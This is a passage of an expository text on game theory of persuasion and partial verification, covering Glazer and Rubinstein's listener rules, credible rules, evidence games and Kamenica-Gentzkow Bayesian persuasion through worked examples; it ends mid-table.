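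A speaker's lies would be less of a problem if he cared about the listener's exact opinion of him and not just whether the listener says yes. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, consider a programmer who wants a firm to think his total score in mathematics and coding is as high as possible. The firm can test only one skill. It asks him what share of the total comes from mathematics, then tests mathematics with that probability and coding otherwise.

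Suppose a job candidate's scores are 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding, so mathematics accounts for 3/4 of his total. If he reports that share truthfully, the firm sees either 0.6 and divides by 3/4, or 0.2 and divides by 1/4, and gets a total of 0.8 either way. If he says the share is a half, the firm gets 1.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, which still averages 0.8. He gains nothing by lying, and the firm learns both scores exactly from one test. But if the firm hires anyone with a total of at least 1, the same lie gives him an even chance of a job he would never get by being honest. So Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, who can only accept or refuse, generally cannot learn everything this way.

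### A random check and a random verdict

When the speaker chooses what to show, the listener never needs to randomize whether to accept. Doing so gives everyone who can make a given statement the same chance of acceptance, whether or not their request is justified. Randomly choosing which claim to check gives truthful speakers a better chance than liars, because a truthful speaker passes every check and a liar passes only some.

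For example, suppose there are three yes-or-no aspects, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the request is justified if at least two aspects favour the speaker. The listener may check one aspect. The table compares three rules by the speaker's chance of acceptance. Under the first, the listener tosses a coin to decide whether to accept a speaker who shows him a favourable aspect. Under the second, the speaker names two aspects he claims are favourable, and the listener checks one of them at random and accepts if it is favourable. Under the third, the listener accepts anyone who can show that aspect 1 or aspect 2 is favourable.

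| Favourable aspects | States | Coin toss over acceptance | Random check of two named aspects | Aspect 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 in two states, 0 in the other |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors out of 8 | | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The random check has an error probability of 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without chance, and no rule does better. Each of the three states with exactly two favourable aspects forms an L with the two states in which only one of those aspects is favourable. Any rule makes at least one expected error in each L. Let J and U be the expected numbers of errors in states with two favourable aspects and with one. Each state with one favourable aspect appears in two L's, so J + 2U ≥ 3. The total is therefore at least 1.5 errors across the eight states, or 3/16. The listener faces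 the same problem when a speaker wants to show that the median of three values is above 1/2, except that the speaker chooses which value to reveal. In that case the listener cannot get below two errors.

### The best rule as a linear programme

The search for an optimal rule is also easier when the listener does the checking. Write (i, j) for the state in which the first aspect has value i and the second has value j, and κ(i, j) for the listener's error probability there. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, with finitely many states, he should solve this problem:

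minimise Σ p(x) κ(x), with every κ(x) at least 0 and

κ(i, j) + κ(i, s) + κ(t, j) ≥ 1

whenever (i, j) is justified and (i, s) and (t, j) are not.

When the speaker chose what to show, the κ's had to be whole numbers, which made the problem hard. Here they can be fractions, so the problem is a linear programme. It has at most one constraint for each pair of states, or at most 10,000 for a hundred states, and a computer can solve it quickly.

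By the L-principle, the errors of every rule satisfy the constraints, so no rule can do better than the solution. The listener still needs a rule that does as well. Let a(i) be the smallest κ in the solution among unjustified states whose first aspect is i, and b(j) the smallest among those whose second aspect is j. Either value is 1 if there are no such states. The constraints then imply that κ(i, j) + a(i) + b(j) is at least 1 in every justified state.

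The listener refuses anyone who reports an unjustified state. If the speaker reports a justified state (i, j), the listener refuses with probability κ(i, j), checks the first aspect with probability at most a(i), and checks the second with probability at most b(j). He can always choose these probabilities so that they add up to 1. When he checks, he accepts if the aspect matches the report.

A speaker in an unjustified state (i, s) has to lie about something. If he tells the truth about the first aspect and lies about the second, he succeeds only when the listener checks the first, which happens with probability at most a(i). Since a(i) is the smallest κ among unjustified states with that first aspect, it is no larger than κ(i, s). The same reasoning applies if he tells the truth only about the second aspect, and he always fails if he lies about both. A justified speaker can tell the truth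 and succeed with probability 1 − κ(i, j). The listener therefore errs no more often than in the solution.

For the judge with three possible times, the solution sets κ to 1/2 in the three states where the witnesses agree and to 0 elsewhere. Every a(i) and b(j) is then 1/2, and the judge tosses a fair coin to choose between the witnesses. The construction also shows that the listener needs to know only whether a claim is true and gains nothing by setting further conditions on the value he finds.

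### Why a fair coin is enough

The probabilities in an optimal rule could in principle be awkward numbers, such as 0.37. With two aspects they need not be. There is always an optimal rule in which the listener responds to a report of a justified state in one of four ways:

- he refuses;
- he checks one particular aspect;
- he tosses a fair coin to decide which aspect to check;
- he tosses a fair coin and either refuses or checks one particular aspect.

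Once the listener has fixed the a's and b's, the smallest possible error in an unjustified state (i, s) is the larger of a(i) and b(s), because the speaker will tell the truth about whichever aspect gives him the better chance of persuading the listener. In a justified state (i, j), the smallest possible error is 1 − a(i) − b(j), or 0 if that is negative.

Suppose some of the a's and b's in an optimal solution are not 0, 1/2 or 1. The listener can raise all those between 0 and 1/2 by a small amount and lower all those between 1/2 and 1 by the same amount, or do the reverse. Two numbers that were equal stay equal, and two that added up to 1 still do. Each error probability therefore changes at a constant rate, and the reverse move changes it by the opposite amount. At least one of the two moves does not increase the total error, and the listener can continue in that direction until one of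 the numbers reaches 0, 1/2 or 1. He repeats this until every a and b has one of these values. If every κ(i, j) does too, only the four responses remain.

Glazer and Rubinstein conjectured that a justified speaker would always be either certainly accepted or certainly refused, and that only unjustified speakers would ever face a half chance. The mathematician Noga Alon showed that they were only partly right and proved the corrected version. In one example with 56 equally likely states, every optimal rule refuses at least one justified speaker exactly half the time.

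### The worst case

If the lawyer now wants to show that the two testimonies match, the request is justified in only I of the I² states, where I is the number of possible times. If the judge checks a random witness, any lawyer can claim that both witnesses named the same time, choosing one that at least one of them did name, and succeed with probability at least one half. With ten possible times, the judge wrongly accepts with probability one half in each of the 90 unjustified states, which adds up to 45 errors. If he refuses every request, he makes only ten errors, and no rule makes fewer, because the ten justified states belong to ten L's with no state in common.

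With three possible times, checking at random and refusing everybody each give three errors in nine states, an error probability of 1/3. This is the highest error probability that any set of states and probabilities can force on a listener who checks one of two aspects. Let δ be the probability that the request is justified. If the listener refuses everybody, his error probability is δ. If he checks one aspect at random, he never refuses a justified request and accepts an unjustified one at most half the time, so his error probability is at most (1 − δ)/2. He can therefore keep his error probability to 1/3 or less by refusing everybody when δ is at most 1/3 and checking at random when δ is higher.

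The listener's guarantee is weaker when there are more aspects and he can still check only one. With three aspects, the speaker may have to lie about only one, and a random check then misses the lie two-thirds of the time. The listener's error probability from random checking could be as high as 2(1 − δ)/3, and choosing the better of the two rules guarantees only an error probability of at most 2/5.

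### When a fixed threshold is enough

In the example with two test scores, the listener does not need to randomize. Checking one score at random would give him an error probability of 1/4, compared with 1/6 under the 2/3 threshold.

Suppose that each of the two aspects lies between 0 and 1 and that all combinations are equally likely. Glazer and Rubinstein found that an optimal rule with one fixed threshold for each aspect exists if two conditions hold. First, raising either aspect never turns a justified request into an unjustified one. Second, the set of unjustified states is convex, meaning that any state on a straight line between two unjustified states is also unjustified. For example, if a speaker with one very good score and one very bad score should fail, and so should a speaker with those scores reversed, then a speaker with two middling scores halfway between them should fail too.

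When both thresholds are below 1, exactly half of the speakers who just reach the threshold on the first aspect and fall short on the second must have justified requests. Otherwise, the listener could reduce his errors by moving the threshold. In the example, these speakers have a first score of 2/3 and a second score between 0 and 2/3, and their requests are justified if the second score is at least 1/3. In other problems, a rule may pass this kind of test without being the best. For example, if there are four possible times for the witnesses and the judge accepts anyone who can show a 3 or a 4, he makes four errors, and he cannot improve by changing what he accepts from just one witness. To get down to three errors, he has to start accepting a 2 from both witnesses.

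If the set of unjustified states is not convex, checking a randomly chosen aspect may produce fewer errors than any threshold rule. Suppose each aspect is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the request is unjustified if either aspect is 1 or both are 2. Higher values always help, but the set of unjustified states is not convex, because it contains (1, 5) and (5, 1) but not (3, 3), which is halfway between them. Without chance, the listener makes at least five errors, for instance by accepting everyone whose first aspect is at least 2. If he checks an aspect at random, he wrongly accepts half the time in nine of the ten unjustified states. He never accepts in the tenth, (1, 1), because no justified state contains a 1. The total is 4.5 errors, which is the minimum.

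The conditions apply only when there are two aspects. In the example with three yes-or-no aspects, whether the request should be accepted also depends on a total, and favourable aspects always help, but the listener still does better by randomizing.

People may not use a threshold even when it is optimal. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) report a laboratory game with two scores from 1 to 9. An optimal listener in this game can always check the higher claim, but people did so only about 65 per cent of the time.

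### Costly checks and limited lies

Economists had studied checks before, but mostly ones that cost money. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers a firm that knows what its project has earned and an investor who can find out only through an expensive audit. They agree beforehand when there will be an audit and how much the firm will pay. Without an audit, the payment has to be a fixed sum, because otherwise the firm would always report the earnings that required the smallest payment. If audits can't be random, the best contracts have the firm pay this sum when earnings are high, and request an audit and pay less when they are low. This looks like a bond with a provision for bankruptcy. As insurance, the same contract has a deductible, because small losses are not worth the cost of verifying a claim.

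In Townsend's model, the firm asks for the audit, and the contract gives it a financial reason to do so when its earnings are low. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can check for free, but he has to decide what to check and cannot use money to reward or punish the speaker. Random checks can help in both cases. Townsend showed that random audits can be better for both sides than the best fixed plan.

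Another approach limits the lies people can tell instead of checking a claim. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, assumed that the reports a person can make depend on the truth about him. They worked out when the *revelation principle* still holds, meaning that anything a scheme can achieve can also be achieved by one under which everyone reports truthfully. The principle can fail, as it did for the listener who got exactly the applicants he wanted only by letting the middle ones exaggerate.

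Glazer and Rubinstein explain why checking one claim differs from allowing only reports that are true about at least one aspect. Under such a restriction, an applicant who did well only in his first job could report that both went well, and so could one who did well only in his second. An employer who hears this report cannot tell which half is true. If he accepts it, he hires both applicants and errs with probability 1/2. Checking the first job would expose the applicant who did well only in his second.

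## Whether the listener has to be bound by the rule

After announcing a rule, the listener hears a statement and can work out which speakers would have made it. If most of them have unjustified requests, he may regret having promised to accept. A *credible rule* is one he would still want to follow at that point. More exactly, there must be a strategy for choosing statements that is optimal for the speaker under the rule and makes each of the listener's responses optimal given who is likely to be speaking.

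### A guest for a television programme

In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper, a producer wants a guest with strong political views, so the producer should accept only hawks and doves. The candidate is a hawk or a dove with probability 0.2 each, and a pretender or ignorant with probability 0.3 each. A hawk can make a hawkish statement, a dove can make a dovish one, and a pretender can make either. Any candidate can keep silent, and an ignorant one can do nothing else.

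A naive producer asks only which candidates could have made the statement he hears. A dovish statement rules out the hawk and the ignorant candidate, so the chance that he is talking to a real dove is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, and he refuses. He refuses candidates who make hawkish statements for the same reason. He turns everybody away and errs with probability 0.4.

If he instead accepts anyone who makes either statement, he is wrong only about the pretender, and his error probability is 0.3. No rule does better, because a pretender can say anything that a hawk or a dove can say, so the producer can keep him out only by turning away both kinds of genuine guest. The naive producer goes wrong by counting the pretender twice, once against the dove and once against the hawk, although a pretender makes only one statement.

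Suppose the producer reconsiders his rule after hearing a dovish statement. If he thinks that pretenders always pose as doves, the chance that the speaker is a real dove is again 0.4, and he should break his rule. If he thinks that they pose as each type half the time, the probability of a real dove is 0.2 and that of a pretender posing as one is 0.15, so the chance is 4/7 and he should keep to the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein call the even split a knife-edge condition, but the producer is willing to accept both statements as long as pretenders pose as doves between one-third and two-thirds of the time.

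Refusing everybody is also credible. If the producer never accepts, no candidate gains by speaking, so they may all keep silent. A silent candidate is then genuine with probability 0.4, and the producer is right to refuse. If a candidate did speak, the producer could suppose he was a pretender. So a credible rule need not be a good one, and a producer who can bind himself has the advantage that he can announce which of the two rules he will follow.

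### Why the best rule survives

Glazer and Rubinstein proved that if there are finitely many states and the listener can only accept or refuse, every optimal rule is credible. Their proof treats the listener as an official in charge of the bridges over a river. Each type of person who wants to cross can use only certain bridges. Some types are welcome and others are not, but the official cannot tell them apart, so he can only choose how likely each bridge is to be open. Everyone takes whichever of their bridges is most likely to be open. The official wants to maximize the number of welcome people who cross minus the number of unwelcome ones.

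Each bridge stands for a statement, and opening the bridge means accepting the statement. The policy with the largest net flow of welcome people has the smallest probability of error. The official's policy is credible if people can divide themselves among their best bridges so that no open bridge carries more unwelcome than welcome people, and no closed bridge attracts more welcome than unwelcome people.

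The argument is simplest when every bridge is either open or closed. Suppose the policy is optimal, but one open bridge carries mostly unwelcome people. If some of them can use another open bridge where welcome people are in the majority, they can switch without losing anything, and the imbalance shrinks. They may also move in a chain, with some going from the first bridge to a balanced one while others leave the balanced one for a third.

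If no such move is left and the bad bridge still carries mostly unwelcome people, the official can close it along with all the balanced bridges that its unwelcome users could reach in this way. None of the unwelcome people on these bridges can use a bridge that stays open, so they are all stranded, while some of the welcome people may still get across elsewhere. The closed bridges carried more unwelcome people than welcome ones, so closing them raises the net flow, which means the original policy was not optimal. Similarly, if too many welcome people were stuck at closed bridges, the official would gain by opening them.

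If every pretender takes the dovish bridge, it carries 0.2 welcome and 0.3 unwelcome, while the hawkish bridge carries 0.2 welcome and 0 unwelcome. Moving a third of the pretenders to the hawkish bridge leaves 0.2 welcome and 0.2 unwelcome on the dovish one. If pretenders could not use the hawkish bridge, the producer would do better to close the dovish one, so his best rule would not have included accepting doves.

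### Lies that keep the listener to his rule

When the listener can check one aspect of the state, a credible rule must also make him willing to check the aspect that the coin selects. Glazer and Rubinstein showed in 2004 that the fair-coin rules in that model are credible, and they gave the speaker's strategy explicitly. The strategy comes from the *dual* of the linear programme that finds the best rule. The dual is a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here it assigns a weight to each L and maximises the total weight, provided that the weights of all the L's containing a given state add up to no more than that state's probability. Finding L's with no state in common, which proved several of the earlier rules optimal, is a simple way to choose such weights.

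In the example of the judge with two witnesses, each witness names nine, ten or eleven o'clock. The L's whose justified states are "nine, then ten", "nine, then eleven" and "ten, then eleven" can each be given a weight of 1/18. Each state in which the witnesses agree belongs to two of these L's, so the weights on that state sum to its probability, 1/9. The three L's have a total weight of 3/18, or 1/6, which equals the judge's error probability under the coin toss.

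The weights also describe how the lawyer should lie. If his request is justified, he tells the truth. Otherwise, for each L that contains his state, he claims that L's justified state with probability equal to the L's weight divided by the probability of his state. A lawyer whose witnesses both say nine therefore claims "nine, then ten" half the time and "nine, then eleven" the other half.

When the judge hears "nine, then ten", the claim is true with probability 1/2, both witnesses say nine with probability 1/4, and both say ten with probability 1/4. If he refuses without checking, he is wrong half the time. If he questions one witness and releases the suspect when the answer fits, he is wrong a quarter of the time, whichever witness he picks, so he is willing to choose between them by tossing the coin. Each of the lawyer's possible lies then succeeds half the time, so the lawyer is willing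 to lie in these proportions.

The same balance appears in every problem of this kind. After any report of a justified state, speakers lying about the first aspect are exactly as likely as speakers lying about the second, and neither group is more likely than the truthful speakers. The weights used to prove that no rule can do better therefore also specify the lies that make the best rule credible.

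In 2014 Sher extended the result to conversations in which the speaker claims a state and the listener asks for one of the statements available in it, even where the L's no longer capture all the listener's constraints. When the problem has foresight, the maximum flow determines how the speaker lies. In the example with eight states, the flow paired probability 1/16 from the unjustified state 8 with state 1 and 2/16 with state 5. A speaker in state 8 therefore shows *a* a third of the time, like a speaker in state 1, and *e* otherwise, like a speaker in state 5. Then three-fifths of the speakers who show *a* and half of those who show *e* have justified requests, so the listener is willing to accept both.

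### A third option

Glazer and Rubinstein also gave an example in which the best rule is not credible, because the listener has three actions. In a hiring version of it, a candidate suits a senior post with probability 0.4 and a junior post with probability 0.6. Junior candidates can prove they are junior or say nothing, and senior candidates can only say nothing. The firm gains 1 if it gives a candidate the right post, loses 1 if it gives the wrong one, and gets 0 if it hires nobody. All candidates prefer the senior post to the junior one and the junior one to no job.

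If the firm uses no lotteries, its best rule is to give the junior post to anyone who proves to be junior and to hire nobody else. Junior candidates then prove they are junior, because otherwise they would get nothing, and the firm earns 0.6 on average. But a candidate who proves nothing must then be senior, and the firm would like to give him the senior post. If junior candidates expect this, they will hide their proof.

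A firm that cannot commit earns 0.2. For example, it may give everybody the junior post, which is right with probability 0.6 and wrong with probability 0.4. If few junior candidates hid their proof, the firm would give the senior post to everyone who proved nothing, and then all the junior candidates would hide theirs. In this case commitment triples the firm's earnings.

Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, showed that neither commitment nor randomising helps the listener, however many actions he has, if his utility is a *concave* function of the speaker's. This means that, as the listener's action gets better for the speaker, each further gain to the speaker adds less to the listener's payoff, or takes more away, than the gain before it. The condition always holds with two actions, since there is only one such gain.

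The hiring example violates this condition for senior candidates. The firm loses 1 by giving such a candidate the junior post instead of no job, and gains 2 by giving him the senior post instead of the junior one. It would rather turn him away than give him the junior post, which is why a threat to hire nobody is useful.

Suppose instead that the firm gets −1 for turning away a senior candidate, 0 for giving him the junior post and 1 for giving him the senior one, and that candidates value both steps up equally. The firm's payoffs are now concave. Its best rule is to give everybody the junior post, which earns 0.6. It doesn't need to commit to this rule as long as at least a third of the junior candidates say nothing. If fewer did, it would want to give the silent candidates the senior post.

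### When the speaker can show everything he has

Glazer and Rubinstein showed that some equilibrium matches the best rule, but wrote in 2006 that they knew of no general principle that explained this. There may be other equilibria that don't match it, as the producer who refuses everybody illustrates. *Evidence Games: Truth and Commitment* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) gives conditions under which a whole class of plausible equilibria matches the best rule.

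In an evidence game, the speaker holds some hard evidence and may show all or part of it. The listener chooses a number, such as a salary, and the speaker wants it to be as high as possible whatever evidence he holds. For any belief the listener may have, one number is best for him, and he does worse the further he moves from it in either direction. Hart and colleagues study *truth-leaning* equilibria, in which a speaker shows everything if he would get the same reward either way, and there is always a tiny chance that he shows everything even if this lowers his reward. Every truth-leaning equilibrium gives the same result as the best rule the listener could commit to.

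Their main example is a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can show good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90, while those with bad news hide it. The dean therefore pays everyone who shows nothing that group's average worth, (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75 = 50.

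The dean gains nothing by committing to a salary scale in advance. To get professors to reveal bad news, he would have to pay them at least as much for revealing it as for showing nothing, but he wants that information only so that he can pay them less. He can separate two kinds of professor only when the one with more evidence is worth more, and that professor will show the evidence without a promise.

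Truth-leaning matters when evidence is mixed. Suppose that 20 per cent of professors have only an acceptance and are worth 102, while 5 per cent have both an acceptance and a rejection and are worth 42. The others are as before. In one equilibrium, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone the overall average of 60. He ignores any acceptance letter because he assumes that its owner is hiding a rejection. This equilibrium is not truth-leaning, because if professors occasionally showed everything they had, a lone acceptance letter would come from someone worth 102, and the dean could no longer ignore it.

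Hart and colleagues apply this result to the right to remain silent. A law that forbids jurors to hold a defendant's silence against him is a commitment by the legal system. In an evidence game, such a commitment cannot improve on the truth-leaning equilibria, in which the listener draws conclusions from silence. Hart and colleagues therefore argue that the law should let jurors draw such conclusions. Their argument assumes that the court cares only about fitting the punishment to the crime and can vary the punishment finely.

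Many decisions, however, are yes or no, and truth-leaning equilibria may then not exist. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives the example of a regulator who must approve or reject an aircraft design. Half of all designs are bad, and the makers of bad designs have unfavourable test results two-thirds of the time. The regulator loses twice as much by approving a bad design as he gains by approving a good one, so he approves only if the design has at least a 2/3 chance of being good.

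If every maker disclosed bad results, a silent maker's design would be good with probability 3/4 and the regulator would approve it, so makers with bad results would start to hide them. If they all hid them, the probability would be 1/2 and the regulator would reject every design. Hiding would then gain them nothing, so a truth-leaning maker would go back to disclosing. The regulator's best rule is to reject everything, and it is still credible as long as at least a quarter of the makers with bad results hide them.

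### Several speakers with evidence

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extended the result to several speakers, such as departments competing for the one post a dean can give out. They proved that the dean does not need to commit to a rule or use lotteries. The dean also does not need to consider what the departments believe about one another, because each department has the same best strategy whatever the others do.

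If each department can either prove its value exactly or prove nothing, the best rule has the dean work out each department's expected value if it proves nothing, allowing for the chance that it is hiding a low value. In the professor's case this figure was 50. The department with the highest figure is the favourite and gets the post unless another department proves a value above that figure, in which case the post goes to whichever department proves the highest value.

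Commitment adds nothing because it cannot help the dean separate the better departments from the worse ones among those that prove nothing. The dean would like to treat the better ones more generously and the worse ones less generously. The better ones would like that too, so if they have not come forward, they must lack the evidence, and a promise from the dean cannot provide it. The worse ones would reveal themselves only if that got them more generous treatment.

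The result requires that each speaker can show all his evidence at once and that one speaker's information is unrelated to another's. The listener's payoff must be a weighted sum of the speakers' interests, where each speaker's weight depends on his own information, though the listener may also have a stake of his own. Speakers can want different things, as when some employees want an assignment and others want to avoid it, but each speaker's preferences may differ between states only by being reversed.

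| Result | Listener's decision | What the speaker wants | Evidence | What holds without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006 | Accept or refuse | Acceptance in every state | May be limited | Some equilibrium matches each optimal rule |
| Sher, 2011 | Several actions, with concave payoffs | The same ranking in every state | May be limited | Some equilibrium matches the best rule |
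| Hart and colleagues, 2017 | A number, with one best value for any belief | A higher number in every state | Speaker can show all of it | Every truth-leaning equilibrium matches the best rule |
| Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2019 | A choice affecting several speakers | One ranking or its exact reverse | Each speaker can show all of it | Some equilibrium matches the best rule |

The last two results do not cover the employer who can see only one reference, because an applicant with two good references cannot show both. None of the four results deals with commitment by the speaker, which can matter even when commitment by the listener does not. For example, in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022), a speaker who can pass on one of many true anecdotes tends to choose an extreme one, but chooses a representative one if he can commit beforehand.

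### Must speakers lie in the right proportions?

A pretender who expects the producer to accept both statements has no reason to vary which one he makes. He could always pose as a dove, and then the producer should stop believing anyone who claims to be one. The theorem guarantees that a suitable mix of the two statements exists, but not that pretenders will choose it.

Some rules don't depend on such a division. In the two-task example, the listener accepts anyone who can prove a score of at least 2/3. Suppose every speaker shows his higher score, t. His other score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to t, and his request is justified if that score is at least 1 − t, which has probability (2t − 1)/t. This is 1/3 for a score of 0.6, 1/2 for a score of 2/3 and 3/4 for a score of 0.8. Since the probability is at least 1/2 only when t is at least 2/3, a listener who had never announced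 a rule would choose the same threshold.

The rule for five facts is even safer. The listener accepts two favourable facts from the same group, {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Only one unjustified speaker can show any given acceptable pair, and at least two justified speakers have no other acceptable pair to show. For facts 1 and 2, those two justified speakers have facts 1, 2 and 4 and facts 1, 2 and 5. So at least two-thirds of the speakers who show any acceptable pair have justified requests, whichever pairs the other speakers choose to show.

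Jiang's test of equilibria also helps the producer. He supposes that the listener's payoffs vary slightly in ways the speaker cannot see, so a more convincing statement always has a slightly better chance of being accepted. If most pretenders posed as doves, the hawkish statement would be more convincing, and pretenders would switch to it until they were evenly split. The same test can rule out other mixtures. If aircraft makers got a tiny reward for honesty, exactly a quarter of those with bad results would hide them as the reward shrank to zero. But if they get no such reward and are slightly unsure of the regulator's payoffs, hiding always offers some chance of approval, so all those with bad results hide them.

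Glazer and Rubinstein thought a rule could be plausible without being credible. In their 2004 paper they pointed out that a listener may keep to his rule for reasons outside the model, such as protecting his reputation. For example, a producer who interviews candidates every week has more to lose by breaking his word than one who will never hold another interview. They also considered credibility a weak test, because it allows the listener to believe anything after a statement no speaker was expected to make.

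Commitment can also be worth more with real people than the theory predicts. Osun and Ozbay (2025) ran an evidence game in the laboratory for *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*. When listeners could commit, they judged speakers more accurately, and speakers earned more overall. Osun and Ozbay attribute this to an aversion to lying, which leads some people to reveal bad news even when it costs them money.

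The dean's problem shows how such an aversion can make a promise valuable. Suppose a professor would give up as much as 10 in salary to avoid hiding a rejection. If the dean commits to paying about 53 to professors who show nothing and 43 to those who show a rejection, professors with rejections will reveal them, and both salaries will be closer to the professors' worth than the 50 he paid before. Without the commitment, he would pay only 30 after seeing a rejection, and professors would hide it again because doing so would bring them at least 50.

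## Bayesian persuasion, where the speaker designs the evidence

In Bayesian persuasion, the speaker designs the evidence before he knows the state, whereas in the models so far he chooses among pieces of evidence that already exist. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much he can gain this way from a listener who understands exactly what the speaker is doing.

### The prosecutor and the judge

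A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law then requires him to report the full result.

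Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everybody, since each defendant is probably innocent. If it always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, another 30 people. A defendant with an incriminating result is then guilty with probability 1/2, so the judge is willing to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

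The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She correctly convicts 30 people, correctly acquits 40 and wrongly convicts 30, so she is right 70 per cent of the time. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone without any evidence.

If the investigation incriminated 31 innocent people, fewer than half of the incriminated defendants would be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption barely changes the result. If she acquits when indifferent, the prosecutor can incriminate 29 innocent people and get 59 convictions instead of 60. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin proved in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) that how a listener breaks ties usually doesn't affect what the speaker can get. With finitely many states and actions, tie-breaking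 has no effect if every action the listener might take is the only best one for some belief.

### Beliefs must average to the prior

A *posterior belief* is the probability a listener assigns to a state after seeing the evidence. The judge's posterior belief in guilt is 1/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. These average to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, her prior. Posterior beliefs must average to the prior for any investigation, because a judge who expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average should already be more confident.

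Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction on the beliefs a speaker can produce. Suppose the prosecutor wants the judge to have posterior belief μ with probability τ. He needs a result that occurs with probability μτ/0.3 if the defendant is guilty and (1 − μ)τ/0.7 if he is innocent. For μ = 1/2 and τ = 0.6, these probabilities are 1 and 3/7, as in his best investigation. He can therefore choose the judge's beliefs first and then design an investigation that produces them.

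For example, the prosecutor could leave the judge with a belief in guilt of 0.1 half the time and 0.5 the other half. These beliefs also average 0.3, but she convicts only 50 of 100 defendants, and five of the 50 she acquits are guilty. The prosecutor would do better to incriminate those five as well, because he could then incriminate five more innocent people and she would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed more generally that, under the speaker's best rule, a listener who takes the action the speaker likes least is certain that it is right, while a listener who is persuaded is usually only just persuaded.

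### The smallest concave function above the payoff

Let v(μ) be the speaker's payoff when the listener has belief μ and acts on it. For the prosecutor, v is 0 when μ is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. An investigation that leads to two posterior beliefs corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph of v, and the speaker's average payoff is the height of that line at the prior. The line from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1) has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, and no other line between two points on the graph is higher there.

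Doing this for every prior gives a new function V, which is 2μ up to μ = 1/2 and 1 from there on. V is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v, where concave means that a straight line between two points on the graph never rises above it. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the value of V at the prior is always the most the speaker can get. He gains from persuasion if V is higher than v there, as it is for the prosecutor at any prior between 0 and 1/2.

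If v is concave, V equals v, so the speaker can do no better than to reveal nothing. If v is convex, he should reveal everything.

Suppose a donor thinks a charity's programme works with probability 0.3. If his donation equals the square of the probability he assigns, the charity gets 0.09 by revealing nothing. If it reveals whether the programme works, it gets 1 three times in ten, or 0.3 on average. If he gives the square root instead, the charity gets about 0.55 by revealing nothing and still averages 0.3 by revealing whether the programme works. If he gives the probability itself, evidence makes no difference to the average donation.

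Because the judge's decision is yes or no, the prosecutor's payoff is a step function of the judge's belief, which is neither concave nor convex, so he reveals some of the truth. Bad news doesn't hurt him when the judge was going to acquit anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that a speaker always gains from persuasion when there is some news he would want to share if he had it, and a slight change in the listener's belief would not change what the listener does by default.

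### Finding the best design

A graph is useful only when there are two or three states. With more states, the speaker can solve a linear programme. Its variables are the probabilities of recommending each action in each state, and its constraints ensure that the listener wants to follow every recommendation.

Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a financial adviser whose client will buy one of two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to have a low, medium or high short-term return. The client wants the highest short-term return, but the adviser cares about the long term, when only medium stocks do well. If the adviser says nothing, the client buys a medium stock with probability 1/3. If the adviser reveals everything, the probability is still 1/3, because the client takes a high stock whenever there is one. The adviser's best plan is to recommend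 the medium stock when exactly one stock is medium, and otherwise to recommend either stock at random. The client then does best to follow the advice, and buys a medium stock with probability 5/9.

With 20 such stocks, there are about 3.5 billion states, too many to write out the linear programme. Dughmi and Xu found a fast method for the case in which the stocks are independent and have the same odds. If no payoffs are negative, an adviser can also rate each stock without looking at the others and still get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible result. When the stocks are independent but have different odds, even calculating how well the best plan does is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the adviser can draw random samples of the states, a fast method gets as close to the best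 plan as he likes, as long as the client will follow advice that is very slightly against his own interests.

### If the judge commits first

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor exploits this. The comparison below uses their numbers but lets the judge commit to a decision rule before the prosecutor designs the investigation.

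Suppose the judge announces that she will convict only if the evidence makes guilt certain. An incriminating result won't lead to a conviction if any innocent person could receive it, so the prosecutor's best investigation reveals the truth. The judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants and is always right. If she instead requires a 3/4 probability of guilt, his best investigation incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and ten innocent ones, and she is right 90 per cent of the time.

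| Situation | Who commits | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor knows the truth and can say anything | Nobody | 0 | 70 |
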